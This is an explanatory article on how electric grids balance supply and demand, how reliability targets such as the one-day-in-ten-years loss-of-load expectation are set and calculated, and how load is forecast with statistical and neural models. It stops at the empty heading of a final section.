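# Electricity load forecasting and reliability standards as probabilistic guarantees

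## How a grid balances supply and demand, and what a reliability target promises

An electric grid connects power plants to the homes, shops and factories that use their output. Grid planners can't be certain how much electricity customers will want or whether the plants will be able to supply it, because demand depends on the weather and on what millions of people choose to do, and any plant can break down. So they forecast demand, calculate the risk of a shortage, and arrange for enough plants to keep that risk below a limit. In most of North America, the limit is one day with a shortage in ten years.

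Load is the power that customers draw at a given moment, usually measured in megawatts (MW). Demand means the same thing here.

### The power balance and frequency

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generators and discharging batteries must supply power at the instant customers draw it. Most large generators are heavy rotating machines that turn in step with one another. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021) compares a whole grid to one big machine that all of them drive. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes and enforces technical rules for the continent's high-voltage grids.) These machines give up some of their rotational energy and slow down when load exceeds generation, and they speed up when generation exceeds load.

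Frequency measures that speed. In North America the current should alternate 60 times a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). A reading below 60 means the grid is short of power at that moment, and a reading above 60 means it has too much. North America has four large grids of this kind, each with its own frequency: one east of the Rockies, one west of them, one in Quebec and one in Texas.

Somewhere on these grids a generator fails every day, and the response comes in layers. For the first few seconds the spinning mass of the remaining machines covers the gap, at the cost of speed. Then the governors act. A governor is a device on a generator that works much like a car's cruise control: it detects the drop in speed and feeds in more steam, gas or water. Engineers describe its sensitivity by its "droop", the percentage change in frequency that would call for the unit's entire output. With the typical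 droop of 5 percent, and leaving aside the small deviations that governors ignore,

extra output ÷ full output = (fall in frequency ÷ 60) ÷ 0.05.

A fall of 0.3 Hz is 0.5 percent of 60 Hz, so the governor raises the unit's output by 10 percent of its maximum, if the unit has that much to spare. Governors only stop the fall. Over the next one to ten minutes, control-room software sends plants instructions that bring the frequency back to 60 Hz. Over the following hours, operators start more plants so that the grid can withstand the next failure.

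Balancing supply and demand depends on operating reserves, which are capacity that is running below its limit or can start quickly. If reserves are too small to cover a shortfall, frequency keeps falling. Motors slow down as it falls and draw less power, which reduces the shortfall slightly. But power plants disconnect themselves at abnormal frequencies to avoid damage, and NERC (2019) warned in a petition that such disconnections could lead to widespread blackouts. Each disconnection increases the shortfall, so frequency falls further and more plants disconnect. This can continue until the whole grid loses power, and restarting it is slow because most plants need outside electricity to start.

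### What operators do as supply runs short

Operators try to stay far from that point, and they start with the measures that hurt customers least. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, first starts additional plants, draws down some of its reserves and calls on customers who have agreed to use less power. If reserves continue to shrink, it declares an emergency. The table gives the three emergency levels from ERCOT's *2026 Energy Emergency Alert Overview* (2026).

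| Level | Trigger | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserves below 2,500 MW, with no recovery expected within 30 minutes | Imports from neighbouring grids (up to 1,220 MW); plants that can switch over from another grid (up to 2,184 MW) |
| 2 | Reserves below 2,000 MW, with no recovery expected within 30 minutes, or frequency below 59.91 Hz for 15 minutes | Appeals to the public to save power, if not already made; cuts by large industrial customers paid to stand ready (up to 1,000 MW); slightly lower voltage (1,200 to 1,300 MW) |
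| 3 | Reserves below 1,500 MW, or frequency below 59.8 Hz for any length of time | Load shedding |

Operators do not always declare the alert levels in order. On a hot evening in September 2023, reserves and frequency fell so quickly that ERCOT skipped the first level and declared the second, Utility Dive reported. ERCOT lifted the alert a little over an hour later.

Load shedding means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. ERCOT tells each local utility how many megawatts to drop, in proportion to the utility's share of past peak demand, and the utility decides which neighbourhoods lose power. Ideally, the cuts rotate. NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) describes a standard procedure in which each group of circuits loses power for 20 to 30 minutes, then gets it back while another group is cut off. As a backup to the operators, relays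 automatically cut off blocks of customers within seconds, or fractions of a second, once frequency falls to a preset level.

ERCOT has ordered load shedding four times: 500 MW in December 1989, 1,000 MW in April 2006, 4,000 MW in February 2011 and 20,000 MW in February 2021, during Winter Storm Uri. ERCOT's rule of thumb is that one megawatt serves about 250 homes when demand peaks.

### Adequacy, security and faults on local wires

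Grid reliability has two parts, resource adequacy and operational security. Resource adequacy is having enough generation and other resources to meet demand, with allowance for breakdowns and weather. Operational security, which NERC calls "operating reliability", is the ability of a running grid to survive a sudden fault, such as a short circuit or the loss of a large plant. If there are too few plants to meet demand, the grid is no longer adequate, but the operator can keep it secure by shedding load. A grid with more than enough plants can still black out in seconds if a fault spreads from line to line.

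Security and adequacy also call for different kinds of rules. Security rules mostly list failures the grid must withstand, and an engineer can check each one. Eto, LaCommare and colleagues (2019) explain in *Distribution system versus bulk power system* that mandatory rules require operators to run the high-voltage grid so that losing one or two elements, whether plants or lines, will not interrupt supply to customers. Adequacy is harder to reduce to a list because a shortage usually requires several problems at once, such as a heat wave, four broken plants and a windless evening, and no affordable number of plants would cover every combination. Planners have to decide how unlikely a shortage must be, which is why adequacy targets are statements about probability.

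Most of the outages that customers experience start on the local wires, such as when a tree falls on a line or a car hits a pole. Eto and colleagues analysed records from 90 utilities that serve about 45 percent of US customers. In the 2014 data, local distribution accounted for at least 94 percent of the time that customers spent without power and 92 percent of the interruptions. NERC puts the local share of interruptions at 80 percent but doesn't explain how it derived that figure, whereas Eto and colleagues used utility records that separate local interruptions from the rest.

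High-voltage failures also account for little of the time customers spend without power. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) calculated in *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025) that the average customer lost 11 hours of service in 2024, 80 percent of it to hurricanes and other major events. Ordinary faults account for about two hours in a typical year. Failures of the high-voltage system left the average customer without power for about 15 minutes a year between 2013 and 2021, according to *Explained*, a 2024 fact sheet from NREL, a federal energy laboratory. Those 15 minutes include transmission failures as well as shortages of generation.

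An adequacy target governs little of this. As a rough calculation, suppose a grid has exactly one shortage day in ten years, and rotating cuts reach every customer once that day for half an hour. The average customer then loses three minutes a year to shortages, compared with two hours to ordinary local faults. Households can therefore tell almost nothing from their own blackouts about whether their grid meets the target. Shortages still matter because they can hit a whole region at once, in the worst weather, and because a mishandled one can cause the grid to collapse.

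### Hours, seasons and years

Grid operators plan on three time scales, and each needs its own forecast.

Grid operators forecast hourly load for the coming hours and days, mainly from the weather forecast and the calendar. They use the result to decide which plants to start and how much reserve to hold. An error at this range raises costs or uses up reserves, and operators find out almost immediately.

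Seasonal planners assess whether existing plants can meet the likely peak in the coming season. There is no time to build anything, but operators can postpone maintenance or line up customers willing to cut their use. NERC publishes assessments for each summer and winter; its *2025–2026 Winter Reliability Assessment* (2025) covers December to February. Since nobody can forecast the weather months ahead, planners work with scenarios. For the winter of 2024–25, ERCOT had a typical case with a peak of 77,883 MW and an extreme case of about 91,200 MW. Texas RE, the regional body that monitors the Texas grid, recorded an actual peak of 80,376 MW, a little above the typical case and far below the extreme one.

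Years ahead, planners have to decide what to build, and the forecast depends on population, industry and new kinds of customer as much as on weather. NERC's long-term assessment looks ten years out. The peak forecasts in it are "50/50" forecasts: the actual peak has an even chance of landing above or below the number. A grid with only enough plants for its forecast peak would thus face a peak above its capacity in about half of all years, even if no plant ever broke down. The allowance against this is the reserve margin,

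reserve margin = (capacity − forecast peak) ÷ forecast peak,

so that a grid with 115,000 MW of capacity and a forecast peak of 100,000 MW has a margin of 15 percent.

Forecasts for the same summer can differ widely. ERCOT's *2025 State of the Grid* (2026) gave a multi-year forecast of 102,624 MW for the summer 2026 peak. That figure included all the load from large new customers whose arrival transmission companies had vouched for. When ERCOT counted only a quarter of that load, the forecast dropped to 94,610 MW. By June the seasonal estimate was about 92,200 MW, as reported in Axios' *Texas grid braces for record summer demand* (2026). On July 22 load reached 91,100 MW, a record at the time, according to EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026). The seasonal estimate was about 1,100 MW above that record, while the higher multi-year forecast was more than 11,000 MW above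 it. Decisions about building power plants have to rely on the multi-year forecast.

### Who sets the targets and who checks them

In the United States, no single body sets the adequacy target. NERC, a not-for-profit organisation overseen by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), sets mandatory reliability standards. But Congress limited its authority in the U.S. Code's *Electric reliability* section, which excludes local distribution from its definition of the bulk-power system and does not authorise either NERC or FERC to order new plants or enforce adequacy standards. NERC can still warn of shortfalls, and it reports each year on whether every region seems likely to have enough supply.

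Grid operators, regional reliability councils and state commissions set the targets, and their roles vary by region. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, has its board approve a binding margin. MISO, which covers much of the middle of the country, sets one every year, but the states can override it. In New York, a separate reliability council sets the margin. Most of these bodies calculate the margin from the same limit of one day in ten years. ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that oversees parts of PJM and MISO, describes the target margin as the number of megawatts needed to meet that limit. The resulting percentages still differ widely. NERC lists 18.6 to 26.3 percent for PJM over the next five years, and 8.1 percent in summer and 19.1 percent in winter for MISO. Operators count capacity in different ways, and their plants and weather differ, so a margin that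 is generous on one grid may be thin on another.

ERCOT is the exception. It was formed in 1970, has run the Texas grid as an independent operator since 1996, and serves more than 27 million customers, who account for about 90 percent of the state's load. It owns no plants or power lines but directs the companies that do. The Public Utility Commission of Texas and the state legislature oversee it. Because Texas is a separate grid, it can get little help from its neighbours. The table above lists 1,220 MW of emergency imports, which is little more than 1 percent of the July 2026 peak. For years ERCOT had only a non-binding target margin of 13.75 percent. The state commission adopted a reliability standard in 2024.

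### The sense in which a target is a guarantee

In everyday speech a guarantee is a promise about what will happen. A reliability target is narrower than that. Planners build a model of the grid, with its plants, their breakdown rates, the weather and the load. Inside that model they calculate the risk of a shortage, and they check that the result is below a stated limit. If *M* is the model, *P* the planned set of plants, *R* the measure of risk and *r* the limit, the claim is

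*R*(*P*, *M*) ≤ *r*.

Under the one-day-in-ten-years standard, *R* is the loss-of-load expectation (LOLE), the expected number of days per year on which supply falls short at some point, and *r* is 0.1. Australian planners instead limit the expected amount of energy that customers want but do not get to 0.002 percent of the total. Calling any of these standards a probabilistic guarantee means only that the inequality holds.

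Shortages can happen even if the model is perfect. If shortage days arrived independently, at exactly the permitted rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of at least one in a given decade would be 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 percent. In reality they cluster, since a cold spell lasts for days, so the same average means fewer decades with shortages but more shortage days in each of them. A decade with one shortage or none does not show whether the planners got it right. This makes the guarantee hard to test, because any one grid's record is too short to provide much evidence about an event this rare.

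A more serious weakness is that the model can be wrong. NERC's baseline assumes that equipment will be available as often as it has been in the past, that new plants will open on schedule, and that customers who have promised to cut their electricity use will do so. It also excludes cyberattacks and sabotage. If one of these assumptions fails, the inequality can still hold in the model while the grid runs out of power. NERC acknowledges that its projections are "not predictions of what will happen".

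Competent analysts can disagree about the model, too. In January 2026 NERC placed ERCOT, PJM and MISO among the regions at high risk of shortages within five years (Power Magazine, 2026). Five weeks later, in *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) replaced NERC's assumptions about new plants, imports and demand with others they considered more complete, and found lower risks. They wrote for four environmental groups with an interest in the answer, which is a reason to check their inputs carefully. But each result can be correct for its own model, and calculations within either model can't show which one better matches the grid that Texas or New Jersey will have in 2030.

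## Forecasting the combined demand of millions of customers

Customers don't tell the grid operator when they will cook dinner or turn on a heater, and forecasts for a single home are often wrong by 15 to 30 percent, even an hour ahead. For a large grid, the average error is about 1 or 2 percent.

### Why the total is easier to forecast than its parts

Suppose that *n* customers each use μ kilowatts on average, and that each one's use varies around that average with a standard deviation of σ (the typical size of the swings). If the customers vary independently, their variances add up, so the total has an average of *n*μ and a standard deviation of σ√*n*. Therefore

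relative fluctuation of the total = σ√*n* ÷ *n*μ = (σ ÷ μ) ÷ √*n*.

Customers' fluctuations partly cancel out, as when one family turns its oven on while another turns its oven off. If each customer's use fluctuates by 50 percent, the combined use of a hundred customers fluctuates by 5 percent and that of a million by 0.05 percent.

No real grid is that steady, because customers have a lot in common. A hot afternoon starts air conditioners all over the region at once. If every pair of customers has a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

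relative fluctuation = (σ ÷ μ) × √((1 − ρ) ÷ *n* + ρ).

The first term under the root shrinks as customers join, but the second stays the same. Even with a correlation of only 0.01, the total load of a million customers fluctuates by about 5 percent, a hundred times as much as if they were independent. Almost all the variation in a big grid's load therefore comes from shared causes, mainly temperature, the hour, the day of the week and holidays. Forecasters have to model these causes, which they can measure or look up in a calendar, but they can ignore when individual customers use their ovens.

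Sevlian and Rajagopal (2014), in *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting*, tested this on a year of meter readings from more than 180,000 customers of Pacific Gas & Electric, a Californian utility. They put customers into random groups of different sizes, from a single home to about 100,000, and forecast each group's load. The errors of their day-ahead model closely fitted

error in percent = √(3,562 ÷ *W* + 41.9),

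where *W* is the group's average hourly consumption in kilowatt-hours and the error is a standard deviation relative to average load. For one home using 1 kWh an hour, this gives 60 percent. For a hundred such homes it gives 8.8 percent, and for 100,000 it gives 6.5 percent. Beyond about a thousand homes, adding more barely helped. The remaining 6.5 percent came from shared causes that their fairly basic model had missed, and a better model can lower it. Their best hour-ahead model got down to 1.2 percent.

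More recent methods show the same pattern. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels*, forecast hourly load for the next four days at several points on the German grid. Their best model's average error was 19 percent of load on low-voltage feeders, local cables that each carried roughly 17 kW to a small group of customers. It was 2.2 percent on the high-voltage grid of Baden-Württemberg, where load averages about 6,500 MW. They used weather data that a forecaster would not have had in advance, so errors in practice would be somewhat larger.

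### What an average error hides

The usual measure is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE):

MAPE = average of |actual − forecast| ÷ actual, × 100 percent.

On a load of 80,000 MW, a MAPE of 1.5 percent means a typical error of 1,200 MW. That is nearly half of the 2,500 MW of reserves below which ERCOT declares its first emergency level.

MAPE also counts a forecast that is too high the same as one that is too low, though the first mostly wastes money and the second can leave the grid short. Because it averages over every hour of the year, it can hide large errors in the hours when the grid is most likely to run out of power. A model that is off by 1 percent in 8,700 hours and by 10 percent in the 60 coldest, when that risk is highest, has a MAPE of only 1.06 percent. Forecasters often also report the root mean square error, which gives more weight to large misses by squaring each miss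 before averaging.

### One day-ahead model, taken apart

Électricité de France, the country's main supplier, relies chiefly on generalized additive models. Such a model adds up separate curves, one for each cause or small group of causes:

load = constant + *f*₁(temperature) + *f*₂(time of year) + … + error.

Each curve is a spline, a chain of short polynomial pieces that join smoothly. The fitting procedure keeps the curves close to the past data but penalizes bending, so that they don't follow every random wiggle. An engineer can plot each curve and check whether it makes sense, which is harder with a neural network.

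Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, give the full equation of one for French load. Time of day has no curve of its own, because they fitted 48 separate models, one for each half-hour. Each adds up:

- a constant for the day of the week, which differs between summer and winter clock time
- the load at the same time the day before, with a different weight for each day of the week, since Monday follows a Sunday
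- the load at the same time a week before
- curves for the long-term trend and the time of year
- curves for the current temperature and for smoothed versions of it.

The smoothed temperatures matter because buildings warm up and cool down slowly. A half-hourly reading loses half its weight after about seven hours in the faster of the two averages and after about a day and a half in the slower.

Obst and colleagues fitted the model to data from 2012 to August 2019. When tested on data from September 2019 to mid-March 2020, it had a MAPE of 1.39 percent. A standard model that used only past load had a MAPE of 4.10 percent, so using weather and calendar data cut the error by about two thirds. This test, too, used measured temperatures instead of forecasts.

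The temperature curve is roughly U-shaped on grids with both electric heating and air conditioning. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (Zimmermann and Ziel, 2024) covers 24 European countries and reports big differences between them. French load rises steeply in the cold because many homes have electric heating, while German load reacts much less. The numbers below are an invented example for a grid with a load of around 70,000 MW.

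| Temperature (°C) | −5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 18 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added load (MW) | 7,500 | 5,500 | 3,500 | 1,600 | 300 | 0 | 700 | 2,200 | 4,200 |

Suppose that it is Monday evening in January, and the operator wants a forecast for 7 p.m. on Tuesday. The temperature was 5 °C at 7 p.m. today and should be 0 °C tomorrow. With invented weights for the other terms, the sum is:

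| Term | MW |
|---|---|
| Constant for a Tuesday in winter time | 8,000 |
| 0.6 × Monday's load at 7 p.m. (70,000) | 42,000 |
| 0.2 × last Tuesday's load at 7 p.m. (68,000) | 13,600 |
| Trend and time of year | 1,500 |
| Temperature of 0 °C | 5,500 |
| Smoothed temperature of 3 °C | 1,300 |
| **Forecast** | **71,900** |

In this range, each degree changes the load by 400 MW. If the weather forecast is 2 °C too warm, the load forecast will be about 800 MW too low, even if the curve is perfect.

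Holidays are hard to forecast because each comes only once a year, so the data contain few examples. Zimmermann and Ziel separate holidays with a fixed date from those with a fixed weekday. Good Friday lowers German load by a similar amount every year. Labour Day, on 1 May, made almost no difference in 2016, when it fell on a Sunday.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

An operator deciding how much reserve to hold needs to know how far load might rise above the central forecast of 71,900 MW. A probabilistic forecast describes that range with quantiles. The 90th percentile, for example, is a level that load should stay below nine times out of ten. If the model's errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, the 90th percentile would be about 1,280 MW above the central forecast, at 73,180 MW. Errors tend to be larger in some conditions than others, so many forecasters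 fit a separate model for each quantile.

A single outcome can't show whether a quantile was right, but the pinball score gives forecasters a reason to be honest about it. For a quantile τ (0.9 for the 90th percentile), a forecast *q* and an actual load *y*, the penalty is

τ × (*y* − *q*) if load is above the forecast, and (1 − τ) × (*q* − *y*) if it is below.

With a 90th percentile forecast of 73,000 MW, the penalty is 900 points for a load of 74,000 MW but only 100 for a load of 72,000 MW. Raising the forecast by 1 MW reduces the penalty by 0.9 points when load ends up above the forecast and increases it by 0.1 points when load ends up below. These effects cancel on average when load ends up below the forecast nine times out of ten, so forecasting the true 90th percentile gives the lowest expected penalty.

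A set of quantile forecasts is calibrated if load falls below the 90th percentile forecast 90% of the time, and likewise for the other quantiles. A forecaster could achieve this by publishing the same range for every hour, taken from the whole year's loads, but that range would be of no use to an operator. Calibration over a whole year can also hide a dangerous concentration of failures in cold spells. Load should exceed a 90th percentile forecast in about 876 of the year's 8,760 hours, and the yearly count would be the same if all of those hours came during cold spells. Forecasters can correct ranges that miss too often, and conformal prediction does this by a fixed rule, but they still need to check the cold hours separately.

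The Global Energy Forecasting Competitions tested these methods in public. The 2014 contest had tracks for load, prices, wind and solar power, and drew 581 participants from 61 countries (Hong, Pinson and colleagues, *Probabilistic energy forecasting*, 2016). In each of the load track's twelve weekly tasks, contestants had to submit 99 quantiles for every hour of the following month (*A hybrid model of kernel density estimation and quantile regression for GEFCom2014*, 2016). The organisers scored these quantiles with the pinball function. Additive models took the top two places.

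The gains over simple methods were modest. *Lasso estimation for GEFCom2014 probabilistic electric load forecasting* (2016) presents a regression that scored 6.4 and 7.6 percent better than two benchmark models on the same data. Changing how many years of history the weaker benchmark used moved its score by about 3 percent, compared with the regression's 7.6 percent gain over it.

The organisers of the 2017 contest wanted forecasts made before the actual load was known. Hong (2016), in *Instructions for GEFCom2017 qualifying match*, asked for nine quantiles of the load in New England and each of its zones. Hong (2017) reported that 73 of the 177 registered teams entered the main track. One of the winning teams, "simple_but_good", used essentially a plain quantile regression, according to *Quantile Regression for Qualifying Match of GEFCom2017 Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (2018).

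The winner's results depended heavily on the team's judgment about whether to include a trend in the model. *Automatic Model Building in GEFCom 2017 Qualifying Match* (2019) gives the scores for each choice. The team used the trend in three rounds and averaged forecasts with and without it in the other three, beating the benchmark by 12.88 percent on average. It would still have come first with the trend in every round, but if it had left the trend out of every round, the same method would have done 3.12 percent worse than the benchmark and finished eleventh.

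### Neural and pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work uses Transformers, the neural-network design behind language models. Some researchers train one on the load they want to forecast. Others use a model pretrained on a large collection of time series from many fields, which can forecast a new series from its recent history without further training. Amazon's Chronos-2 is a widely tested example.

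Hertel and colleagues compared both kinds with older methods. These are the average errors for Baden-Württemberg in 2024 and 2025, as a percentage of average load:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Copying the last day of the same type (workday, Saturday, or Sunday and holiday) | 5.5 |
| Linear model | 3.7 |
| Chronos-2, without further training | 2.9 |
| Boosted decision trees (a sum of many small decision trees) | 2.9 |
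| Convolutional network, the best of the older neural methods | 2.4 |
| Transformer trained on this load | 2.2 |

Most of the improvement over copying an earlier day's load did not require a Transformer. Chronos-2 forecast well a few hours ahead but badly around holidays. It predicted too much load for Good Friday in 2024, possibly because the previous holiday had fallen on a Saturday and so had hardly changed the load. It also missed the long weekend after Ascension Day and the quiet week before Christmas. Marking long weekends and school holidays in its input lowered the average error only from about 187 to 180 MW.

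The accuracy of the weather forecast can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026) trained Chronos-2 further on load from New England, California and an unnamed utility. Without information about the next day's conditions, its MAPE was between 2.55 and 3.23 percent. With exact information, it fell to between 1.67 and 2.13 percent, though the New England inputs included the operator's own load forecast, so weather doesn't explain all of the improvement there. They then added random errors to the weather and the other inputs. With errors about as large as those of a simple statistical forecast, the benefit disappeared in California. With errors five times as large, Chronos-2 did worse in all three places than with no information about the next day.

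Grid operators have to forecast demand before it occurs, and a live test comes closest to their position. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) has run one since October 2026. At 11:30 each morning, it saves the available data, runs every model on it and stores the forecasts for the next day. It compared 18 days of load forecasts with those of the grid operators in Belgium, the Netherlands, France, and Germany with Luxembourg. Overall, the two pretrained models closest to the operators had 4 and 6 percent more error than they did, and the uncertainty in both figures includes zero. These gaps are small, since 4 percent more than an average error of 2 percent is 2.08 percent. The same two models had 1 to 11 percent less error than the operators everywhere except France, where they had 41 to 59 percent more. Boosted decision trees trained on two years of data had 22 percent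 more error than the operators overall.

Adding weather forecasts changed the load errors of most pretrained models in this test by only a few percent. This is weak evidence about winter, because the data cover a few autumn weeks with no peak in heating or cooling.

A new model's percentage improvement also depends on the method it is compared with. In the same test, copying the previous day's load gave almost twice the error of copying the load from a week earlier, because the previous day's load is a poor guide on Saturdays and Mondays. Any model therefore looks far better when compared with copying the previous day's load.

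Some operators' forecasts still contain predictable errors. In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) used past errors to correct the day-ahead load forecasts that operators had published for seven European zones. The mean squared error fell by between almost nothing and 57 percent, and the gains were generally larger where the published forecast was less accurate. But where the published forecast was already very good, one correction method used alone doubled the squared error, so Kim and colleagues combined several methods and shifted weight towards whichever had done best recently.

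### Forecasts for next season and the next decade

Forecasters can predict load in ordinary hours fairly well months ahead, even without a weather forecast, because much of it depends on the calendar, which is known years in advance. Zimmermann and Ziel forecast hourly load up to a year ahead using temperatures that followed little more than the usual seasonal pattern. In about a quarter of the 24 countries they studied, their accuracy was comparable to that of the operators' day-ahead forecasts.

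Peak demand comes from unusual weather, which a seasonal average smooths out, so planners forecast peaks using weather years. They run the weather of one past year through a load model of the customers they expect in the future and record the highest hourly demand. Repeating this for forty past years gives forty possible peaks. The median is the 50/50 forecast, and a level that only four of the peaks exceed has a one-in-ten chance of being too low. This method treats each past year's weather as equally likely to recur, which becomes harder to defend as the climate warms.

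Errors in economic assumptions can persist for years, whereas a mild year tends to be followed by a harsher one. If a forecast includes a factory that never opens, it overestimates that part of the load every year. Zimmermann and Ziel note that economic shocks can permanently shift the level of load. Economic assumptions can also affect a forecast more than the weather does. ERCOT's forecast for summer 2026 changed by about 8,000 MW depending on how much of the load from large new customers it counted.

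These forecasts are also very hard to score. Planners can check an hourly forecast against 8,760 results a year, but a forecast of the annual peak against only one. Suppose they name a level that the peak should exceed in one year out of ten. If they are right, the chance of ten years without exceeding it is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. If the true risk is twice as high, the chance is still 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent. Ten such years therefore favour the planners' figure over the doubled risk by only about three to one. By then the customers have changed, and the forecasting method probably has too.

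### Conditions outside the data

All these methods rely on people responding to the weather and the calendar as they did in the data. That response can change suddenly, as it did in the lockdowns of 2020, when the error of the French additive model more than tripled. It also changes gradually as customers install solar panels, heat pumps and air conditioners. Regular retraining helps with the gradual changes. Hertel and colleagues got lower errors when they retrained a Transformer monthly instead of yearly.

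Retraining doesn't help with temperatures that rarely occur. Suppose the coldest reading behind the invented curve above was −5 °C, and the forecast is for −15 °C. Extending the curve in a straight line, at 400 MW per degree, gives 11,500 MW of added load. But many heat pumps switch on electric resistance heaters in severe cold, and those use much more power. If that doubled the slope below −5 °C, the added load would be 15,500 MW. The curve could also flatten once every heater was running without a break. The past data fit all three possibilities equally well.

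The probability ranges have the same weakness, because forecasters estimate them from errors made in more ordinary weather. ERCOT's forecasters had few comparable days to work from during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021. A cold spell like that is a tiny part of the record and barely affects a model's average error, but it can account for much of a grid's risk of a shortage.

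## Calculating loss-of-load expectation

The classic calculation of loss-of-load expectation (LOLE) needs only a list of plants and a list of daily peaks.

### A grid with ten plants

Suppose a grid has ten generating units of 100 MW each. Each unit has a forced outage rate of 5 percent, which is the probability that it is broken down when needed. Units break down independently of one another. The daily peak is 650 MW on 80 days of the year and 550 MW on the other 285.

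Planners start with a table of how much capacity might be missing, and they build it one unit at a time. With one unit, there is a 95 percent chance of losing nothing and a 5 percent chance of losing 100 MW. With two, the chance of losing nothing is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 percent. The chance of losing exactly one is 9.5 percent, and the chance of losing both is 0.25 percent. In general, let *P*(*x*) be the probability that at least *x* megawatts are missing. Adding a unit of size *c* with outage rate *q* gives

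new *P*(*x*) = (1 − *q*) × *P*(*x*) + *q* × *P*(*x* − *c*).

If the new unit works, the older ones must account for the whole loss. If it is out, they need to account for only *x* − *c*. After ten rounds, the table looks like this:

| Units out | Capacity left (MW) | Probability | Probability of at least this many out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 59.87% | 100% |
| 1 | 900 | 31.51% | 40.13% |
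| 2 | 800 | 7.46% | 8.61% |
| 3 | 700 | 1.05% | 1.15% |
| 4 | 600 | 0.0965% | 0.1028% |
| 5 | 500 | 0.0061% | 0.0064% |

On a 650 MW day, the grid runs short if at least four units are out. On a 550 MW day it takes five. LOLE is the sum of these probabilities over the year:

LOLE = Σ Pr(available capacity < peak load on day *t*)

= 80 × 0.001028 + 285 × 0.000064 = 0.10 days per year.

This grid is almost exactly at the one-day-in-ten-years limit. It needs a reserve margin of 54 percent, far more than a real grid does, because each unit is a tenth of the total capacity. On a large grid with hundreds of units, individual breakdowns average out, much as customers' habits do.

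The sum is correct even if shortages come in clusters. A unit that breaks down on Monday may still be out on Tuesday, but the expected number of shortage days depends only on each day's probability of a shortage. Looney, Singh and Xie (2026) showed this in *A New Analytical Method and Interpretation of Loss-of-Load Counts*, using a standard test grid with 32 units. They made every unit fail four times as often and recover four times as fast, and LOLE stayed at 1.37 days a year. That is nearly fourteen times the usual limit, although the test grid has a reserve margin of 19.5 percent, about what PJM requires for its much larger grid.

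### Small changes in the inputs

Now raise every peak in the ten-unit example by 10 percent, to 715 and 605 MW. Three broken units are enough to cause a shortage on the busier days, and four on the others. LOLE becomes

80 × 0.0115 + 285 × 0.001028 = 1.21 days per year,

which is twelve times as high. Because risk rises so steeply with load, forecast errors don't cancel out. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all the peaks will be 10 percent above the forecast, an equal chance that they will be 10 percent below it, and an 80 percent chance that the forecast is exact. The forecast is right on average, yet LOLE doubles:

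0.1 × 1.21 + 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.006 = 0.20 days per year.

Using an average outage rate for the whole year can also understate LOLE. Suppose the peaks are again 650 and 550 MW, and severe cold raises every unit's outage rate to 20 percent on a single 650 MW day each year. On that day, the chance of losing at least four units is 12.1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. LOLE rises to about 0.22, and more than half of it comes from that one day. The average outage rate over the year rises only from 5 percent to 5.04 percent. A planner who used 5.04 percent for every day would get an LOLE of 0.104 and miss nearly all of the increase.

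### Simulating thousands of years

The table gives an exact answer, as Singh (2026) stresses in *New and Improved Analytical Methods for Calculating Power System Adequacy Metrics*, whereas a simulation gives only a statistical estimate. The table is also quick to calculate, because in steps of 1 MW it needs at most 3,406 rows, even though the 32 units of the test grid can be working or broken in 4.3 billion combinations. Where both methods apply, they agree. Looney and colleagues calculated 2.020 separate shortages a year on the test grid, and a million simulated years gave 2.023.

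The table works less well for real grids, because cold weather raises load and breaks plants at the same time, and the charge left in a battery at 7 p.m. depends on how much it delivered at 5 p.m. Most planners therefore use Monte Carlo simulation. They generate thousands of possible years at random, go through each one hour by hour, and count the days with a shortage.

PJM (2025) describes such a study in detail. To assess the year from June 2027 to May 2028, its planners took these steps:

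1. They estimated the hourly load for 2027–28 under the weather of each of 31 past years, starting in June 1993.
2. They shifted each year's weather by up to six days in either direction, because a cold snap that once fell on a Sunday could fall on a Monday, when offices are open. This gave 13 versions of each year, or 403 in all.
3. They adjusted each day's load by a random percentage with a standard deviation of 1.2 percent, to allow for errors in the load model.
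4. For each simulated day, they picked at random a past day since June 2012 with similar temperature and humidity, and assumed that the same share of each type of plant would be out. They did this 100 times for each of the 403 load years, which made 40,300 simulated years.
5. They marked every hour in which load exceeded supply, counted the days with at least one such hour, and averaged the count over all the simulated years.

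The last step differs slightly from the formula above, which checks only the daily peak. Singh explains that planners used to assume a grid able to serve the peak could serve every other hour too. That assumption has become less safe as daily load has flattened and as wind and solar have made supply more variable.

In step 4, plants can fail together. If a past cold spell disabled a quarter of the gas plants at once, a simulated cold day can do the same. The planners also schedule maintenance in the simulation, mostly in weeks with low load, but in some years they keep some plants in maintenance during the worst weeks because this has happened in past emergencies.

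The number of simulated years matters because shortages are rare. An LOLE of 0.1 means only about ten shortage days in 100 simulated years, so chance alone would typically shift the result by about 0.03. Simulating 40,300 years produces about 4,030 shortage days. With that many years, LOLE varied by no more than 0.002 in either direction, according to *PJM ELCC / RRS Model Evaluation* by Ming, Li and colleagues (2025), consultants whom PJM hired to review its method.

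### Storage, wind, solar and imports

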